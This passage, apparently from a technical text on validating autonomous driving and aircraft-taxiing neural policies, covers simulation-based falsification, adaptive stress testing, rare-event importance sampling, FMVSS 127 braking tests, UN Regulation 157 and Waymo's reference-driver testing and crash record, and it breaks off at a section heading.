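Scenic is a programming language for describing families of scenarios. A Scenic program specifies which objects are present and how their positions, timing and surroundings may vary. The VerifAI toolkit samples scenarios from the program, runs them in a simulator, checks each run against the specification, and stores every result in a table.

In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) analysed and redesigned a version of Boeing's experimental taxiing system. They varied the aircraft's starting position and angle, the clouds, the rain and the time of day. The aircraft had to come within 1.5 m of the centreline within 10 s and stay there until the 30 s run ended. It succeeded in 55.2% of more than 4,000 random runs and left the runway in 9.1%.

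Plotting the scores against each parameter showed that the system did badly in the early morning, at an intersection with another runway, and on cloudless afternoons. The afternoon failures were puzzling because the runway was bright and clear. Fremont and colleagues noticed that the aircraft's shadow entered the picture after noon. When they switched off shadows in the simulator, the irregular results disappeared. They also replaced the network's estimates with the true position. The system then passed all the failed cases they retested, so the fault was in the network and not the steering code.

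They retrained the network on the same number of images as before, but drew the images from their Scenic program.

| Training images | Runs meeting the specification | Runs leaving the runway |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Boeing's original set | 55% | 9.1% |
| Random samples from the scenario family | 82% | 3.9% |
| Halton samples from the same family | 83% | 0.6% |
| Extra weight on the intersection and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

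The last version did better at the intersection but worse than the other retrained versions on the rest of the runway. In another experiment, Fremont and colleagues took the network trained on random samples and trained it further with 20% more images. The success rate rose from 82% to 85% when the added images were general, but fell to 73% when they all showed the intersection. Adding the failures to the training data can therefore make a policy worse overall, so the new search has to include scenarios the policy used to handle.

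### Searching the detector separately

A camera image has too many pixels for a program to search them all. *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2017) reduced the problem for a simulated emergency-braking system. Radar measured obstacles up to 30 m away, and a neural image classifier had to recognise anything farther off.

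They first ran the system with a perfect classifier and then with one that was always wrong. Some combinations of speed and distance were safe with the perfect classifier but not with the wrong one. A classification error could cause a collision only in these cases, so they were the only ones that needed a search through images. They then generated 1,000 road pictures with a car at different positions and brightness levels, and found that the classifier AlexNet tended to miss cars in the middle of the road.

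Finally, they put the misclassified pictures back into the full simulation. At 25 mph with the obstacle 40 m away, the error led to a collision. At 28 mph and 50 m, a similar error was harmless because the car still had time to brake once the radar detected the obstacle. Another classifier, Inception-v3, missed a car less than 5 m away, which made no difference because the system does not use the camera at that range.

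The method saves effort by ignoring errors that cannot affect the outcome. But it requires a separate detector that engineers can replace with a perfect one, which an end-to-end policy does not have.

### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure, because some failures require such an unlikely series of events that they are hardly worth fixing. At every time step, a search program chooses disturbances, such as a change in a pedestrian's speed or an error in a sensor reading. It receives a reward for causing a failure and a penalty for unlikely disturbances.

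Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, applied the method to a simulated car approaching a crosswalk at 25 mph. The reward for each step was

- 0 if there was a collision,
- −10,000 − 1,000 × (distance to the pedestrian) if the run ended without one,
- −log(1 + M) otherwise,

where M measures how far the disturbance is from what a typical pedestrian and sensor would do. The distance term lets the program learn from near misses.

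One study compared a tree search with deep reinforcement learning. When the pedestrian started 2 m from the centre of the lane, the tree search needed about 491 million simulation steps and reinforcement learning needed 800,000. When the pedestrian started 4 m away, the tree search needed only 1.85 million steps, while reinforcement learning again needed 800,000.

In the collision from 2 m, the pedestrian turned towards the car, and Koren and colleagues blamed the pedestrian. In the collision from 4 m, the pedestrian kept walking, and the car hit them because its rule-based driver model ignored anyone who had not yet entered the road. Developers can correct that fault. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* reports that the original method tends to find unavoidable failures and to repeat the same types. Adding knowledge about driving to the reward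 produced a wider variety of failures.

Searching for a rule instead of a single failed drive can also make the results useful. *Interpretable Safety Validation for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes failures with temporal-logic formulas. In one crosswalk scenario, the formula prescribed an acceleration that brought the pedestrian into the street just as the car passed.

Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, extended the method to camera input. Their network steered a simulated aircraft along a taxiway using images reduced to 8 × 16 pixels. In 400 ordinary simulations, the aircraft was always within about 1 m of the centreline after 20 s. They then allowed each pixel to change slightly. A verification tool computed which changes would alter the steering most, so the search only chose the strength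 and direction of the disturbance for each image.

The search found no failure with changes of up to 2.7% of the brightness range, but changes of up to 2.8% drove the aircraft off the taxiway in 26 steps. Random disturbances were much less effective. The aircraft stayed within 5 m of the centreline, half the distance that counted as a failure, even at 3.5% with the best of 5,000 random patterns applied at each step.

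The search also showed that the network was easiest to mislead in the gaps between the centreline's painted dashes, where the disturbances steered the aircraft across the line. In further runs from different starting points, only aircraft that crossed in a gap reached the edge. However, Julian and colleagues assumed that smaller pixel changes are more likely, without modelling how dirt or glare would alter an image. The failure that the search found is the most likely one under that assumption, but it may not be the most likely one on a real taxiway.

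### Reachability from simulator images

Searches repeat a lot of work because different drives pass through nearly the same states. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (Chakraborty and Bansal, 2022) avoids this by laying a grid over the possible states. For each grid point, the simulator renders one image and the policy outputs one command. The program then works backwards from the unsafe states to find every starting state that leads to them.

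For an aircraft on a taxiway, the grid had about a million points, with 101 values each for sideways position, distance along the runway and heading. The calculation took 6.5 hours, while Chakraborty and Bansal estimate that simulating a drive from every point would have taken 67.5 days.

In one failure, the network started from a small group of positions, mistook a marking at the side of the runway for the centreline and steered off the runway. Random simulation needed an average of 145 runs to hit this failure once. When the researchers covered the marking with a runway-coloured patch, the aircraft taxied correctly. It also taxied correctly at night, when the marking was too dark to see, although other starting positions became unsafe.

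The unsafe set is approximate because the program interpolates between grid points. The grid also grows quickly with each added quantity. At 50 values per quantity, a grid covering a car's gap and speed and a pedestrian's position and speed across the road requires 6.25 million images. A second pedestrian raises this to 15.6 billion, and each change of light or weather requires a new set of images. The method also assumes that the current state determines the policy's input. Many driving policies receive earlier images as well as the current one, so the grid would have to include the recent past.

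### Estimating how often failures happen

None of these searches measures how often a controller would fail in real use. The 9.1% of taxiing runs that left the runway came from a test that sampled starting angles and times of day evenly, but these conditions are not evenly distributed at real airports. To estimate the real failure rate, developers need to know how often each scenario occurs in operation.

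The direct method is to draw scenarios at their natural frequencies and count the failures. If the failure probability is p, the relative error after n independent runs is

√((1 − p)/(np)).

When the failure probability p is 1 in a million, estimating it with a relative error of 10% takes about 100 million runs, which produce about 100 failures. At 10 s per run, this would take one simulator 32 years. *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles* (2019) gives a similar example, in which estimating a probability of 1 in 1,000 with a relative error of 1% requires 10 million samples.

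Importance sampling needs fewer runs because it makes dangerous scenarios more common in the test and then corrects for doing so. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (2016) is an early application to automated cars. If P(x) is the natural probability of scenario x and q(x) its probability in the test, the estimated failure rate is

(1/n) Σ I(xᵢ) · P(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ),

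where I is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The ratio P/q is the weight of each run.

Suppose a pedestrian steps out late at dusk in 1 of every 10,000 encounters, and the car fails in 1% of these cases and nowhere else. Its failure rate is then 1 in a million. If the test uses such scenes in one run out of ten, each failure has a weight of 1/1,000. The test then needs about 100,000 runs to produce the required 100 failures, instead of about 100 million.

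### How the estimate can be falsely low

The saving depends on knowing where the failures are. The estimate is correct on average only if q is positive wherever a failure can happen, and even then the estimate can be badly wrong in practice.

Suppose the time when a pedestrian steps out is normally distributed, and the car fails if the pedestrian is at least 4 standard deviations later than average or at least 3 earlier. The true failure probability is 0.138%, nearly all of it from early pedestrians. Suppose also that the developers know only about the late failures and sample times from a normal distribution centred 4 standard deviations later than average.

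The estimate will be about 0.0032%, 44 times too low. After 10,000 runs, the calculated relative error will be only about 2%, so the estimate will appear to have converged. The chance that those runs include even one dangerously early pedestrian is about 1 in 80 million. If one did appear, its weight would be nearly 500 million or more, and the estimate would rise sharply.

In *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021) prove that this happens in general for examples of this form. They warn that adaptive methods such as cross-entropy carry the same risk, since these methods may concentrate on the failures they find first.

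A partial remedy is to draw some runs from the natural distribution, P. If a tenth of the 10,000 runs came from P, one or two early failures would probably appear, and no weight could exceed 10. This works less well when the program draws new disturbances at every time step, because a run's weight is then the product of the ratios for all its steps. *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (2022) points out that limiting each ratio does not limit the product. A ratio of 1.1 at each of 100 steps gives a weight of nearly 14,000.

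Arief and colleagues instead calculate an upper bound on the failure rate. They train a classifier to enclose the whole failure region, even if that means including some safe scenarios. Their guarantee assumes that any scenario more extreme than a failure is also a failure. This assumption fails for the pedestrian behind the van, because a later start is more dangerous only until the car has passed.

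### Dense reinforcement learning

Choosing q by hand is difficult in ordinary traffic because many vehicles are making decisions several times a second. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a network to choose it. The surrounding vehicles drive naturally most of the time, but at selected moments one of them makes a dangerous manoeuvre with a probability that the network sets.

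Training such a network is hard because almost no moments in normal traffic affect whether a crash happens. The researchers therefore discarded the non-critical moments and joined the critical ones. In one demonstration, this removed 99.3% of the time steps. Reinforcement learning on the remaining steps succeeded, while the same algorithm trained on all the data made no progress.

On a simulated two-lane highway, natural traffic produced a crash in about 1 of every 6 million tests of 400 m each. The trained traffic produced a crash in about 1 of every 300, and after weighting, the two crash rates agreed within the precision of the test. Reaching a 90% confidence interval of ±30% took an average of 91,000 tests with the trained traffic, compared with 190 million with natural traffic.

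Feng and colleagues also found a version of the underestimation problem. When they collected training data with the same network they were training, the crash rate in the test environment rose, which looked like progress, but the final estimate was too low. They avoided this by keeping the data-collection policy fixed.

The researchers then drove a real car on two test tracks among virtual vehicles. Their estimates took 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other to reach a precision that would have required more than 20 million tests in natural traffic. However, the method varied only the other vehicles' movements and the road layout. It did not cover low sun, rain or people in unfamiliar clothing, so its crash rates leave out many of the ways a camera-based policy can fail.

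### Comparing the simulator with a track

A search also finds faults in the simulator. If a pedestrian's image flickers when the van's shadow falls on it, the policy may fail to brake, and the search will return to that scene because its score is low. Some faults hide failures instead. Fremont and colleagues noticed in the taxiing study that their simulator seemed to draw rain only when the setting was about 25% or higher, so a search over lower settings would have tested the controller in dry weather.

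In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) checked simulated failures on a real track. A car turned right at an intersection while a pedestrian crossed, hesitated and walked on. VerifAI varied the start time, the distance the pedestrian walked before hesitating, and how long the hesitation lasted. Of 1,294 simulations, 2% violated the requirement that the centres of the car and the pedestrian stay more than 2.5 m apart.

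The researchers repeated seven of the cases with a real car and a pedestrian dummy on a moving platform. Two of the cases had failed in simulation, and five of their eight track runs were unsafe, including one collision. The other five cases had been safe in simulation, and 14 of their 15 track runs were safe. The simulator was therefore useful for choosing which cases to test on the track, where eight people needed half a day to set up the equipment and another half day for about 25 runs.

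Simulation was much less reliable for predicting a single run. One case had a minimum distance of 4.8 m in simulation and between 3.4 and 14.4 m on the track. When Fremont and colleagues fed the timings measured on the track back into the simulator, the simulated path still differed from the real one by 5 to 11 m or seconds at its worst point. Five repeats of the same simulation also differed, because the driving software did not behave identically each time. When a failure appears once, testers should therefore rerun the simulation several times before trying to explain it.

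Recordings from the car helped explain the six unsafe runs. In four, the planner was at fault, typically because it switched between yielding to the pedestrian and going first. In another, the software wrongly predicted where the pedestrian would walk. In the run that ended in a collision, the software failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. This software relied on lidar, so the results do not show how well simulated camera images would predict a camera-based policy's failures.

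### Reconstructed streets and learned world models

Newer simulators try to make their images look more like real ones by rebuilding streets from recordings of real drives. The policy receives images with real buildings, road surfaces and light, and can still choose its own path. Cercola and colleagues ran their closed-loop tests of Alpamayo 1.5 in scenes of this kind. However, the recordings contain views only from near the original path. As a search moves the car farther from that path, the simulator must generate more of the image without recorded data, and a failure there becomes weaker evidence about the policy.

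A learned world model, such as the video model in which SafeDojo trains policies, generates every image itself. It can produce situations that no one recorded, but it may also make a pedestrian fade away or change speed for no reason. Checking a specification is also harder. An ordinary simulator stores the pedestrian's position, but if a model outputs only video, another network has to estimate the distance to the pedestrian, which adds its own errors.

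Developers can test for faults in the simulator or the scoring rule by running a driver whose behaviour they already know, as Gao and colleagues did with recorded human drives. If the human drive fails on a turn, either may be to blame, so a policy's failure on the same turn is weak evidence against the policy.

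## Testing emergency responses against a fixed standard

A search in simulation can keep finding failures for as long as it runs, so a developer also needs a rule for when an emergency response is good enough. Regulators and companies use two kinds of pass mark. One requires a particular outcome in a specified test, for example that a car driving towards a dummy on a track must not touch it. The other compares the car's response with that of a reference driver, a model of a careful human, in the same situation.

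### The US braking standard

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, took the first approach in 2024 with Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127). The current text, in eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, applies to cars and light trucks of up to 4,536 kg. The vehicle must warn the driver and then brake by itself, without touching the dummy, in six pedestrian tests:

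| Pedestrian dummy | Car's speed | Dummy's speed | Light |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adult crossing from the right, near the car's right side | 10–60 km/h | 5 km/h | Day |
| Adult crossing from the right, at the car's centre | 10–60 km/h | 5 km/h | Day and dark |
| Adult crossing from the left | 10–60 km/h | 8 km/h | Day |
| Child coming out from behind two parked cars | 10–50 km/h | 5 km/h | Day |
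| Adult standing with their back to the car | 10–55 km/h | 0 km/h | Day and dark |
| Adult walking ahead in the same direction | 10–65 km/h | 5 km/h | Day and dark |

The tester may choose any speed in the range, and runs the dark tests with both low and high beams. A vehicle that slows down but still hits the dummy fails the test.

In similar tests with other vehicles, the car must avoid a stopped vehicle at 10 to 80 km/h without help from the driver. At 70 to 100 km/h, the driver brakes, but only one second after the warning and at about half of full braking (0.4 g), so the system has to add the rest. Further tests use a vehicle moving at 20 km/h and one that brakes while the car follows it.

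The test with the child is closest to the running example. The parked cars stand at least 2.2 m to the right of the path of the test car's centre, and the child walks out 1 m beyond them. At the minimum spacing, a camera on the car's centreline gets a clear view of the child about 1.65 s before the child reaches the middle of the path. At 50 km/h, the car is then 23 m away and needs 19 m to stop. A car passes if it takes no more than about 0.78 s to brake fully, and it hits the child at 25 km/h if it takes 1 s.

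In the dark, the crossing adult walks for about 3 s before the car would reach them. At 60 km/h, the car is about 48 m away when the adult starts walking and needs 26 m to stop, so it has time to spare if it detects the adult early. Early detection is the hard part because, apart from the car's headlamps, the track may have no more than 0.2 lux of light, about as much as a full moon gives.

### What the track tests leave out

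The daylight tests require at least 2,000 lux, so the standard has no tests between 0.2 and 2,000 lux. That range includes dusk and most street lighting. The policy in the earlier search example, which braked late at dusk, could therefore pass every test. The standard also excludes rain, fog, wet roads, dirty sensors and driving towards a low sun.

The test also gives no credit for caution. From 4 s before the expected contact, the tester keeps the car at the chosen speed until it warns or brakes, even if the policy would have slowed down for the parked cars.

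The test also measures the whole vehicle, so a car with a conventional braking system running beside the learned policy can pass even if the policy never responded to the dummy. This may be acceptable to the car's buyer, but a developer who wants to evaluate the policy has to repeat the tests with the conventional system disconnected. Varying the dummies' clothes and build is also useful, because the dummies follow a published specification and a network can learn to recognise them specifically. SMIRK's trouble with the construction worker suggests that clothing can matter a lot.

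Two further tests, both run in daylight at 80 km/h, check for false braking. In one, the car drives over a steel roadworks cover, which can return a strong radar echo. In the other, it drives between two parked vehicles 4.5 m apart. The car fails if it adds 0.25 g (2.5 m/s²) or more to any braking by the driver, so a car that brakes unnecessarily at 2 m/s² still passes.

Neither test has much to do with the mistakes a camera network can make, such as braking for a shadow. The rules even keep the test car from passing under bridges. Truck drivers have told US regulators that shadows from overpasses set off their automatic brakes, according to *NHTSA*, a trade-press report from Land Line. Their trucks are too heavy to be covered by FMVSS 127, but the same shadows appear in the images from a car's camera.

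Euro NCAP, Europe's consumer crash-test programme, uses similar scenarios, including a child behind parked cars and adults at night. Its results go into a star rating, so a car with weak braking loses points but stays on sale. Euro NCAP has also given partial credit when a car hits the dummy at a reduced speed, which rewards braking even when a collision is unavoidable, as with the pedestrian at 15 m.

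### The proposed delay

Large manufacturers must meet FMVSS 127 from 1 September 2029. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving that deadline to 1 September 2031, and the deadline for small manufacturers from 2030 to 2032. The title of its press release, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, is misleading because the extension is only a proposal. The public has 60 days to comment after the proposal is officially published, and the 2029 deadline stands until NHTSA issues a final rule.

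NHTSA's main reason is that 2025 models had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light in preliminary tests. In the notice, which Land Line quotes, the agency worries that manufacturers may be unable to certify their vehicles in time and so could not sell them. The agency also asks for data on false braking.

Safety groups want the earlier date. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety calls the delay unnecessary and dangerous for everyone on the road (Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*). The group finds it especially puzzling because the same government department is speeding up the introduction of driverless cars, which also rely on automatic braking. When the rule came out, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety called its long lead time unnecessary (IIHS, 2024). NHTSA previously estimated that the rule would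 save at least 360 lives and prevent at least 24,000 injuries a year, according to a translated Reuters report on Boursorama (*Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*).

Carmakers want changes to the requirements as well as more time. Their trade association sued in January 2025, calling the rule practically impossible to meet with available technology. The association considers it unrealistic to require cars to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 100 km/h, and predicts that the rule would cause erratic braking. The court has put the case on hold, according to The National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*.

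The tests of 2025 models support NHTSA's view that many current cars would fail the standard. They support a delay less strongly, because those cars did not have to meet the standard and a deadline is meant to make manufacturers improve. The press release gives no failure rates or contact speeds, so it is unclear whether the cars nearly stopped in time or hardly reacted.

### The careful driver of UN Regulation 157

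A track test covers only the situations on its list, but a reference driver can set a pass mark for any situation that a simulator can reproduce. This is why regulators began using a reference driver for self-driving cars.

UN Regulation 157 (2021) applies to systems that keep a car in its lane and take over the driving on motorway-type roads. It requires that an activated system cause no collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". De Gelder and Op den Camp (2023), in *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable*, point out that the regulation gives no number for either term. The regulation does provide a way to decide which collisions are preventable, by simulating what a skilled and attentive human driver would have done.

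In one of the regulation's driver models, the driver takes 0.4 s to judge the risk and another 0.75 s to start braking. Braking then builds up over 0.6 s to 0.774 g, or 7.6 m/s². The regulation uses this model for cases where another vehicle cuts in, moves out of the lane or brakes ahead. Pedestrians are banned from the roads the regulation covers, so the running example only borrows the model's reaction times.

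At 50 km/h, the driver covers 16.0 m before braking begins, 7.9 m while the braking builds up, and 8.9 m at full braking. The total is about 33 m, compared with 19 m for the car in the running example.

| Pedestrian appears at | Reference driver | Car with a 0.5 s delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 m | Impact at 50 km/h | Impact at 29 km/h |
| 25 m | Impact at 39 km/h | Stops 6 m short |
| 30 m | Impact at 23 km/h | Stops 11 m short |
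| 35 m | Stops 2 m short | Stops 16 m short |

If the pedestrian is 15 m away, the car reaches them after 1.08 s, before the reference driver would begin braking at 1.15 s. A policy that never reacted would therefore do exactly as well as this driver. Between 19 m and 33 m, the car could stop in time but the reference driver could not, so a collision would count as unpreventable even though the car could have prevented it.

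This is tolerable if the reference driver is a minimum, since a regulator or developer can still ask for more. But the reference driver is a poor target for training, because a policy that only had to match it could waste most of the advantage of a machine that reacts in half a second.

"Foreseeable" also needs a numerical definition, and De Gelder and Op den Camp propose a threshold ε, the hourly rate of situations that the developer may exclude as too extreme. If a type of situation occurs n times per hour on average, the developer must cover all but the most extreme share ε/n of its cases. For example, if pedestrians step out once every 10 hours and the threshold is once in 10,000 hours, the share is 0.0001/0.1, so the developer may exclude the most extreme 0.1% of cases. Those are probably the pedestrians who step out latest and move fastest, and a larger ε lets the developer exclude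 more of them from the safety argument.

De Gelder and Op den Camp also let the simulated driver vary from run to run, as real drivers do. Each situation then has a probability of collision, rather than the yes or no that a fixed driver gives. This is more realistic, but someone must also decide how often the simulated driver must avoid a collision for it to count as preventable.

### Waymo's reference driver

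The robotaxi company Waymo based a much larger test on the same idea. Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022), in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, describe how the company used the test before starting driverless service in San Francisco and central Phoenix. They all worked for Waymo, which also built the reference driver, chose the scenarios and ran the tests.

Waymo's reference driver, called NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict"), is sober, alert and always looking at the danger. No real person drives like that all the time. In reconstructions of real fatal crashes, NIEON reduced the risk of serious injury by 84% when it drove the vehicle that had to respond to someone else's mistake.

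The response time comes from recordings of human drivers who had their eyes on the road when a conflict began. People respond faster to a sudden event than to one that develops gradually, so the model has the form

response time = c + k × ramp-up time,

where the ramp-up time is how long the surprising event takes to develop, and c and k are constants. Raising c amounts to choosing a slower part of the human population. Waymo used a lower c, and thus a stricter pass mark, for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than for those with vehicles. Kusano and colleagues do not publish the values.

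The values of k and c can decide whether a car passes. Suppose k is 0.5 and a pedestrian takes a third of a second to emerge from behind a van, 25 m ahead of a car at 50 km/h. If c is 0.5 s, the reference driver responds after 0.67 s and, braking at 8 m/s², stops 3.7 m short. If c is 0.9 s, the driver responds after 1.07 s and hits the pedestrian at 20 km/h. A policy that hits this pedestrian fails against the first reference driver but matches the second on collisions, though either driver could be considered careful.

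NIEON also has an advantage over a human driver. The simulation tries braking, swerving left and swerving right, then counts the best outcome, while a human would have to choose without knowing which would work. This makes the standard stricter, and Kusano and colleagues give it as one reason they do not expect Waymo's system to beat NIEON in every scenario.

### Scenarios, pass mark and results

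In every scenario, Waymo's car must respond to someone else's surprising action. To find the scenarios, engineers combined types of road user, road layout and manoeuvre, removed combinations that could not occur in the service area, and checked the rest against crash records and recordings of human driving. They then looked at how the new cities differed. Waymo's cars had met eight to nine times as many pedestrians there as in its older service area in the Phoenix suburbs, so the team added people breaking out of a crowd, scooter riders suddenly leaving a crosswalk, and a pedestrian jumping from the back of a double-parked truck.

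Scenarios that the reference driver always passes or always fails are little help in judging whether a car is better than that driver. The team therefore varied the response time of NIEON, the reference driver, and checked whether its failure rate changed by a statistically significant amount. If it didn't, they collected more scenarios. The check does not involve Waymo's own software, so the team could not use it to pick scenarios that favoured the car.

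Waymo ran the tests in simulation, mostly with sensor data recorded on a test track. The simulator adds a realistic computing delay by using the 95th percentile of each software module's running time on the road. The team also repeated about 70 scenarios on a track, using soft dummies, and required the simulator to produce at least as many collisions as occurred on the track.

The scenarios fall into 35 groups by type of conflict. In each group, and for vehicles and vulnerable road users overall, Waymo's system had to do at least as well as NIEON on two counts:

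- the number of collisions, leaving out those in which the car was stationary or hit only from behind
- the number of collisions likely to injure someone seriously, meaning an estimated risk of at least 1.5% for a child on foot, 10% for other pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, and 5% in a crash between vehicles.

The system met the criterion across more than 13,000 scenarios, 48% of which involved a pedestrian or cyclist. Kusano and colleagues do not report how many collisions the system or NIEON had, so the margin is unknown. Because the criterion counts collisions by group, the system could also meet it even if it hit a pedestrian whom NIEON would have avoided, provided it made up for this in other scenarios in the group.

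In a separate check of the scenario collection, the team reviewed 419 simulated collisions from test drives in which a safety driver had taken over and Waymo's car was responding to someone else. The existing scenarios did not cover 106 of them (25%), so the team added more scenarios. Nearly half of the missing cases involved vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways in unusual ways.

These results are out of date, since they apply to 2022 software on streets with speed limits of up to 30 mph. *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior* (Stillman, 2026) reports that Waymo later expanded to freeways, then suspended freeway driving after its cars drove through construction zones at speed. It also describes Waymo cars that repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses. Both failures can happen without anyone else making a surprising move, so a test limited to such moves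 could miss them.

### Caution before the emergency

Comparison with a reference driver of this kind tests how well a car reacts once a conflict has begun. If the simulation starts the reference driver at the policy's own speed, a faster approach by the policy leaves the reference driver less able to avoid a collision. In the running example, slowing from 50 to 40 km/h before the parked van lets the car stop for a pedestrian at 15 m. A policy that stays at 50 km/h hits the pedestrian but still passes, because the reference driver also starts at 50 km/h and hits the pedestrian.

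Similarly, in Waymo's tests, one software release had more simulated collisions than its predecessor in a group of scenarios with crossing pedestrians. The old version had braked lightly and passed close by, while the new one braked earlier and harder, which Kusano and colleagues considered more conservative. But the change also affected when the reference driver began its own evasive manoeuvre, so the standard changed along with the software. Measured against that driver, the new version had only one more collision.

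One solution is to start the comparison earlier, say 60 m before the van, and let the reference driver choose its own speed. This requires a model of how much careful people slow down for places that might hide someone. Such a model is harder to fit than a reaction time, because usually nobody steps out and the recording has no event to measure from. Until such a model exists, approach speed has to be checked against its own separate safety goal. Besides using a reference driver, Waymo analyses hazards and replays large amounts of recorded driving with new software.

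### What regulators will ask for

On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must present a safety case showing that their system poses no unreasonable risk. UN News (2026) adds that auditors must check how the company manages safety over the system's whole life, and that simulators and other test environments must meet credibility criteria.

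The regulation takes a different approach from FMVSS 127. While it was still a draft, Japan's co-chair of the drafting group explained that it relies more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a regulatory database. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley, also notes that the parallel global text sets no single performance threshold.

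The regulation does require the system to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". In May 2026 the United Kingdom proposed guidance on this phrase, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026). Under the proposal, manufacturers would explain how they determine and apply that level of safety, and could use either a reference driver or an approach based on behaviour. The behaviour-based approach could include caution, such as slowing down beside parked vans. A manufacturer using a reference driver could choose one who responds in 0.67 s or one who takes 1.07 s, unless the approval authority objects.

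Under the terms that the United Nations (2026) circulated on 30 July, the regulation will apply in every country that belongs to the underlying agreement and has not opted out or objected. The United States does not belong to that agreement but takes part in a separate one. In its *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), NHTSA has asked for public comments on the parallel text.

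China's standard takes effect on 1 July 2027 and covers both robotaxis and cars that need a human as backup, according to *China draws up safety rules for autonomous vehicles*, an AFP report in The Straits Times. Manufacturers must ensure that their systems can match the safety of human drivers. They must also provide a way to override the system, tell buyers about its limits and, where a human is the backup, monitor whether that person is ready to take over. An inspector can check these features directly. Matching human drivers is harder to judge because it depends on which drivers are used for comparison. The average includes driving while drunk or looking at a phone, so it is a much easier standard to meet than that of a careful driver.

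NHTSA plans to return to fixed tests. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, told Stillman that the agency wants to identify "behavioral competencies" for driverless cars and create tests to measure them, so that manufacturers can know "with certainty" whether a vehicle complies. NHTSA intends to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029, but will first ask for comments on what the competencies should be. The construction zones and school buses in Waymo's case are obvious candidates. Published tests would make it harder for a company to choose a lenient standard for itself, but the company could more easily train a policy for the exact scenes in the test.

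An assessor can guard against both problems. For a reference driver, the assessor should ask for its response times, its braking strength, its speed on entering each scenario and its number of collisions in each group. The assessor should then repeat the comparison with a driver that reacts faster. For a set test, the assessor should run unannounced variants with a different dummy, dim light or a wet road, and record the contact speed whenever the car fails to stop.

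## Judging a deployed system by its miles, crashes and recalls

Tests before release can only use scenarios that someone has thought of. On the road, a system also meets situations that nobody anticipated, and its crash record shows how often it handles them badly. Finding out why requires investigating individual incidents.

### How many miles a claim needs

The 3/n bound also applies to miles driven. In 2016 the RAND Corporation applied it to the US traffic death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. A fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate is no higher. One death raises the requirement to 435 million miles, and two raise it to 578 million.

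The number of miles needed depends heavily on the human rate chosen for comparison. RAND's figure counts deaths on all US roads, including motorways. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) counted about 2.2 human-driven vehicles in fatal crashes per 100 million miles on ordinary roads in four urban areas where Waymo operates. Against that rate, 136 million miles without a fatal crash would be enough.

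Comparing a fleet's safety with that of human drivers takes far fewer miles for less severe outcomes, because they are more common. If human drivers have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, a fleet could show that it is safer by driving 0.8 million miles without an injury crash.

### Waymo's crash record

Most robotaxi companies publish little or no mileage data, so nearly all the evidence is about Waymo. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026 and compares its crashes with those expected from human drivers over the same distance.

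| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Pedestrian injured | 7 | 93 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Cyclist injured | 9 | 65 | 86% | 74–94% |

The first three pairs of counts are calculated here from Waymo's published differences and percentages. The intervals are also calculated here, with the human rate taken as exact, so they cover only chance variation in the number of Waymo crashes.

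The human crash rates come from police records in the same areas, weighted towards the districts where Waymo drives most. Waymo raises the human injury-crash rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that are not reported to the police. This correction is uncertain, but without it the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%. The comparison leaves out freeways because Waymo has driven too little on them.

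Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety separately compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers over 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024. They read operators' accounts of 977 incidents and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers (95% interval 60–75%), and 81% fewer crashes with injuries (68–89%). One of the 64 involved a pedestrian and three involved a cyclist, too few to show a difference in either direction.

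### Disputes over the data and the benchmark

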